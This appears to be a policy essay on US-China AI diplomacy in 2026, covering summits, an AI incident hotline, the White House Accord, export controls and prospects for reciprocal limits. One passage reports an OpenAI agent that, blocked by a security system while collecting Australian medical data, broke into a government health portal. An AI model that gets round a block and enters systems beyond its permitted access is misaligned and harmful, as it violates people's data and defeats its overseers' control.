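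Trump gave two reasons for racing, the value of the lead and his doubts about the danger. If he mainly values the lead, a reliable way to catch Chinese cheating might make a deal acceptable. If he mainly doubts the danger, verification won't interest him because he sees no reason for an agreement, though a serious accident might change his mind. Realists expect great powers to refuse limits whoever leads them, but Trump's doubts are personal, and a new president might not share them.

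His adviser David Sacks has also questioned the motives of people who want limits. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes his criticism of Anthropic after its June report on slowing AI development. Sacks argued that the company was comparing frontier AI to nuclear weapons while continuing to build it, and that it wanted the government to protect it from cheaper open models. If the administration sees a proposed limit as a way for one company to protect its business, it is likely to dismiss the evidence for that limit too.

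Some supporters of Trump's position think a slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, points out that open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, fit badly with Amodei's plan. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months, and Leavy fears that the plan would leave this market to China. This is a reasonable objection to a slowdown in America alone, but it would be weaker against an agreement that applied the same rules to Chinese developers.

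### Words from Beijing

Chinese leaders sound more willing. On September 24, during a state visit to Washington, Xi Jinping said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had earlier posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

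"Human control" could mean anything from having an officer approve every missile launch to banning AI that designs its own successors, so almost any government could endorse the phrase without giving up a project it wanted.

Premier Li Qiang also called for a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, and in September 2026 a reporter at a foreign ministry briefing said China had recently founded one. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

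The reporter at the briefing asked whether China was changing its position. China had favoured a broad approach that included ethics and human control, but its new arrangement with the United States looked closer to the narrow one the United States prefers, limited to safety and warnings. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. He did not commit China to any particular limit.

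China also gives up less by taking this position than the United States would. China is behind, so a common cap would stop American developers first. A new organisation that China helped to found would give it influence over other countries' rules, and a UN process that works by consensus could not easily impose anything on it. These advantages don't show that Xi is insincere, but an offer to cap China's largest training runs or to admit inspectors, which Chatham House thinks Beijing cannot accept, would be much stronger evidence of willingness.

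### How Chinese scholars read the American calls

The Fudan analysis, by five researchers at the university's centre for AI governance, appeared 13 days after Anthropic's June report. The researchers were suspicious of the report's timing because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public three days earlier. They also noted that the company had made no clear commitment to slow its own work, and that Amodei had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

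They were also suspicious of Anthropic's work for the US government, citing a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, partly to help it design offensive cyber operations. This is a bigger obstacle to Chinese trust than a share sale, because the same company wants Chinese laboratories to stop work and let others check that they have.

An American realist would recognize much of the researchers' argument. "No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities," they write, and they make no exception for China. They expect AI to advance several generations while diplomats negotiate. They also point out that in May 2026 the Pentagon arranged to use eight companies' AI on its classified networks, which are harder for outsiders to observe.

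But they mainly criticize a pause led by companies, which they think cannot work unless states enforce it. They are more open to agreements between governments. In May, after Trump visited Beijing, Fudan University (2026) had published a more hopeful assessment, which described the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI as "promising". These are scholars' views, not official policy, but they suggest some Chinese experts would take an offer from Washington more seriously than one from Anthropic.

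Each side can interpret the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness or a trick. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the advantage, according to Asia Times. In the United States, Goldstein suspected Beijing of supporting safeguards in order to reduce the American lead.

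### A dialogue and a hotline

The September agreement was the third time in under three years that leaders of the two countries had announced much the same talks. China Central Television (2026), in *中美AI “拐点”？*, recounts that the two governments first agreed to hold talks on AI in 2023 and met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, and in September to establish a dialogue.

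The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons deals with one of the worst possible uses of AI. It was easy to accept, since neither government was known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It has no means of verification and does not limit how capable AI becomes.

Both governments published accounts of what they agreed in September. The White House said the dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, which the White House said both countries had agreed to use. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the same agreement, uses only "artificial intelligence". The difference is harmless, but the two governments were not working from one agreed text. Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists the hotline, officially a communication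 channel for AI incidents, among eight agreed outcomes from the visit.

China Central Television called the hotline an important breakthrough. It also interviewed Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, who said he understood that the line was already operating. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Both assessments could be right, since a hotline can help prevent a war without slowing the AI race.

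China Central Television, citing CNN, reported that an American military AI system wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that AI had helped produce the intelligence report. If the ship had beenChinese, a quick call on the hotline could have prevented a dangerous confrontation.

The hotline would be less useful for accidents inside AI companies, because a government can't warn anyone about something it hasn't heard of. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security system blocked it. The agent then broke into a government health agency's data portal. OpenAI discovered this in August and told Australia on September 10, so Australia waited almost three months even though it is an American ally. A law requiring companies to report accidents to their own governments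 within days would make the hotline much more useful, and either country could pass one without the other's permission.

### What was said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on November 19 at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year and lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control of AI (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

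The two leaders nonetheless agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not explain what it meant. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific promise, telling CNBC that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

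Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, noted that this promise appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The written record from the two summits is therefore thinner than the announcements:

| Subject | Who announced it | What was written down |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident hotline (September) | Both governments | Each government's own account |
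| Guardrails for AI (November) | Trump | No published details |
| Humans in major military decisions (November) | Bessent | Nothing in the released statements |
| Plan for a stable relationship (November) | China | An agreement to draw up the plan |

The last row comes from Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan is for relations in general, so it may or may not cover AI.

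If both governments keep the military promise, it will go well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak requirement, since an officer who approved a hundred AI-chosen targets in a minute would meet it. Each government would also find it very hard to check whether the other was complying, because it can't see how a foreign army makes decisions.

The promise also does not limit the race. Bessent said that the promise had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week, his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test an already fragile improvement in relations.

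### The White House Accord

A rival would learn more from disclosure than from a summit, but Washington has so far arranged only domestic, voluntary measures. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document promises "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

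Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that it is not legally binding. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

Sacks and Amodei interpreted the accord differently. Sacks credited Trump's leadership and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he saw little left to do. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

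It was the administration's third voluntary measure in four months. In early June Trump had signed an executive order that favoured partnerships with companies over compulsory approval of new models. In August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release, though how it would work remained unclear.

The accord doesn't limit how capable models can be or how quickly they can improve, and it gives China no information. Like Anthropic's earlier promise to admit outside evaluators, it would help a future agreement mainly as practice for inspections. But it could also make a law less likely if officials conclude, as Sacks has, that the companies have already solved the problem.

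### Limits that already bind

Both governments have been willing to restrict their own AI companies when the aim was to keep technology from foreigners. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company responded by withdrawing them from all customers.

The order restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from building better ones. Still, it showed that the US government can act within days against the most capable AI in the country when it believes national security is at stake. A lack of power over the companies therefore does not explain Washington's refusal to slow AI development.

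China took a similar step on October 16, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export and one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

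These rules cost companies money, but they are weak evidence of whether either government would accept a limit on its own progress, because a government determined to win the race would impose them too. Chinese developers could keep training more capable models at home, as American developers could after the June order.

Export controls could still help an agreement. To enforce them, officials must decide which technologies matter and find out which companies have them, as they would for a treaty. Beijing could also offer to ease its new controls in exchange for a limit, as Washington already can with its chip controls.

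### What other countries want

Other governments are pressing for more, but without the United States and China, which matter most. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The proposal fits China's preference for the UN, though Beijing might not support it if the oversight applied to its own laboratories. The proposal is also close to what Kratsios rejected in 2025.

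Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

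Neither the United States nor China signed, although signing would have committed them to very little. Even if they stayed out for reasons unrelated to safety, such as not wanting to follow a French initiative, governments that avoid a vague promise to test their models "where appropriate" don't look close to accepting inspectors. The companies' signatures are more encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic went further than their own government, so at least some of the developers that a limit would bind are not the main obstacle.

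### First steps or empty talk

The hopeful interpretation is that agreements between rivals usually start small. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, years before they limited their arsenals. The United States and China now have a hotline too, and an agreed forum where officials can discuss more difficult subjects. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, said the two governments might build trust by starting with easy matters such as farm trade. The two countries also have a common interest. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told China Central Television that the Cold War rivals cooperated because neither wanted a nuclear war, and that no country today wants AI to take control.

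But people remember the 1963 hotline partly because treaties followed it, and small first steps also come before failures. By the end of 2024, the 2023 agreement to hold AI talks had led to one meeting in Geneva and an understanding about nuclear weapons, and the race has sped up since then. A government that wanted to keep racing would also find a dialogue useful, because it could tell worried voters it was dealing with the problem.

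So far the sceptical interpretation describes the race better. Neither government has announced anything that requires developers to train smaller models or delay their work. Their most costly actions have been attempts to keep technology from each other. Yet this is weak evidence that they would refuse reciprocal limits, since neither has publicly offered the other a specific cap and received an answer. The evidence that the United States opposes a global body is much stronger.

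Some future acts would be hard to explain unless a government was seriously interested in limits:

- It uses the hotline to report an accident with its own country's AI before the other side finds out.
- It signs a joint text that defines an AI incident and sets a deadline for reporting one.
- It puts the promise about military decisions in writing and says which weapons and operations it covers.
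- It passes a law that limits how fast its own companies can develop AI, with penalties, instead of only restricting exports.
- It offers to relax an export control in return for a cap on training that would apply to both countries.
- It lets the other side's engineers test a verification method in one of its data centres.

The acts on this list that demand less of a government would be weaker evidence. A government might avoid reporting any incidents by defining them narrowly, but it could hardly fake opening a data centre to foreign engineers. If the two governments kept holding talks without doing any of these things, the sceptics' case would grow stronger each year.

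Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. If they failed to renew it but their officials kept meeting about AI, that would be better evidence that the two countries are willing to accept limits than anything the leaders are likely to say in Miami.
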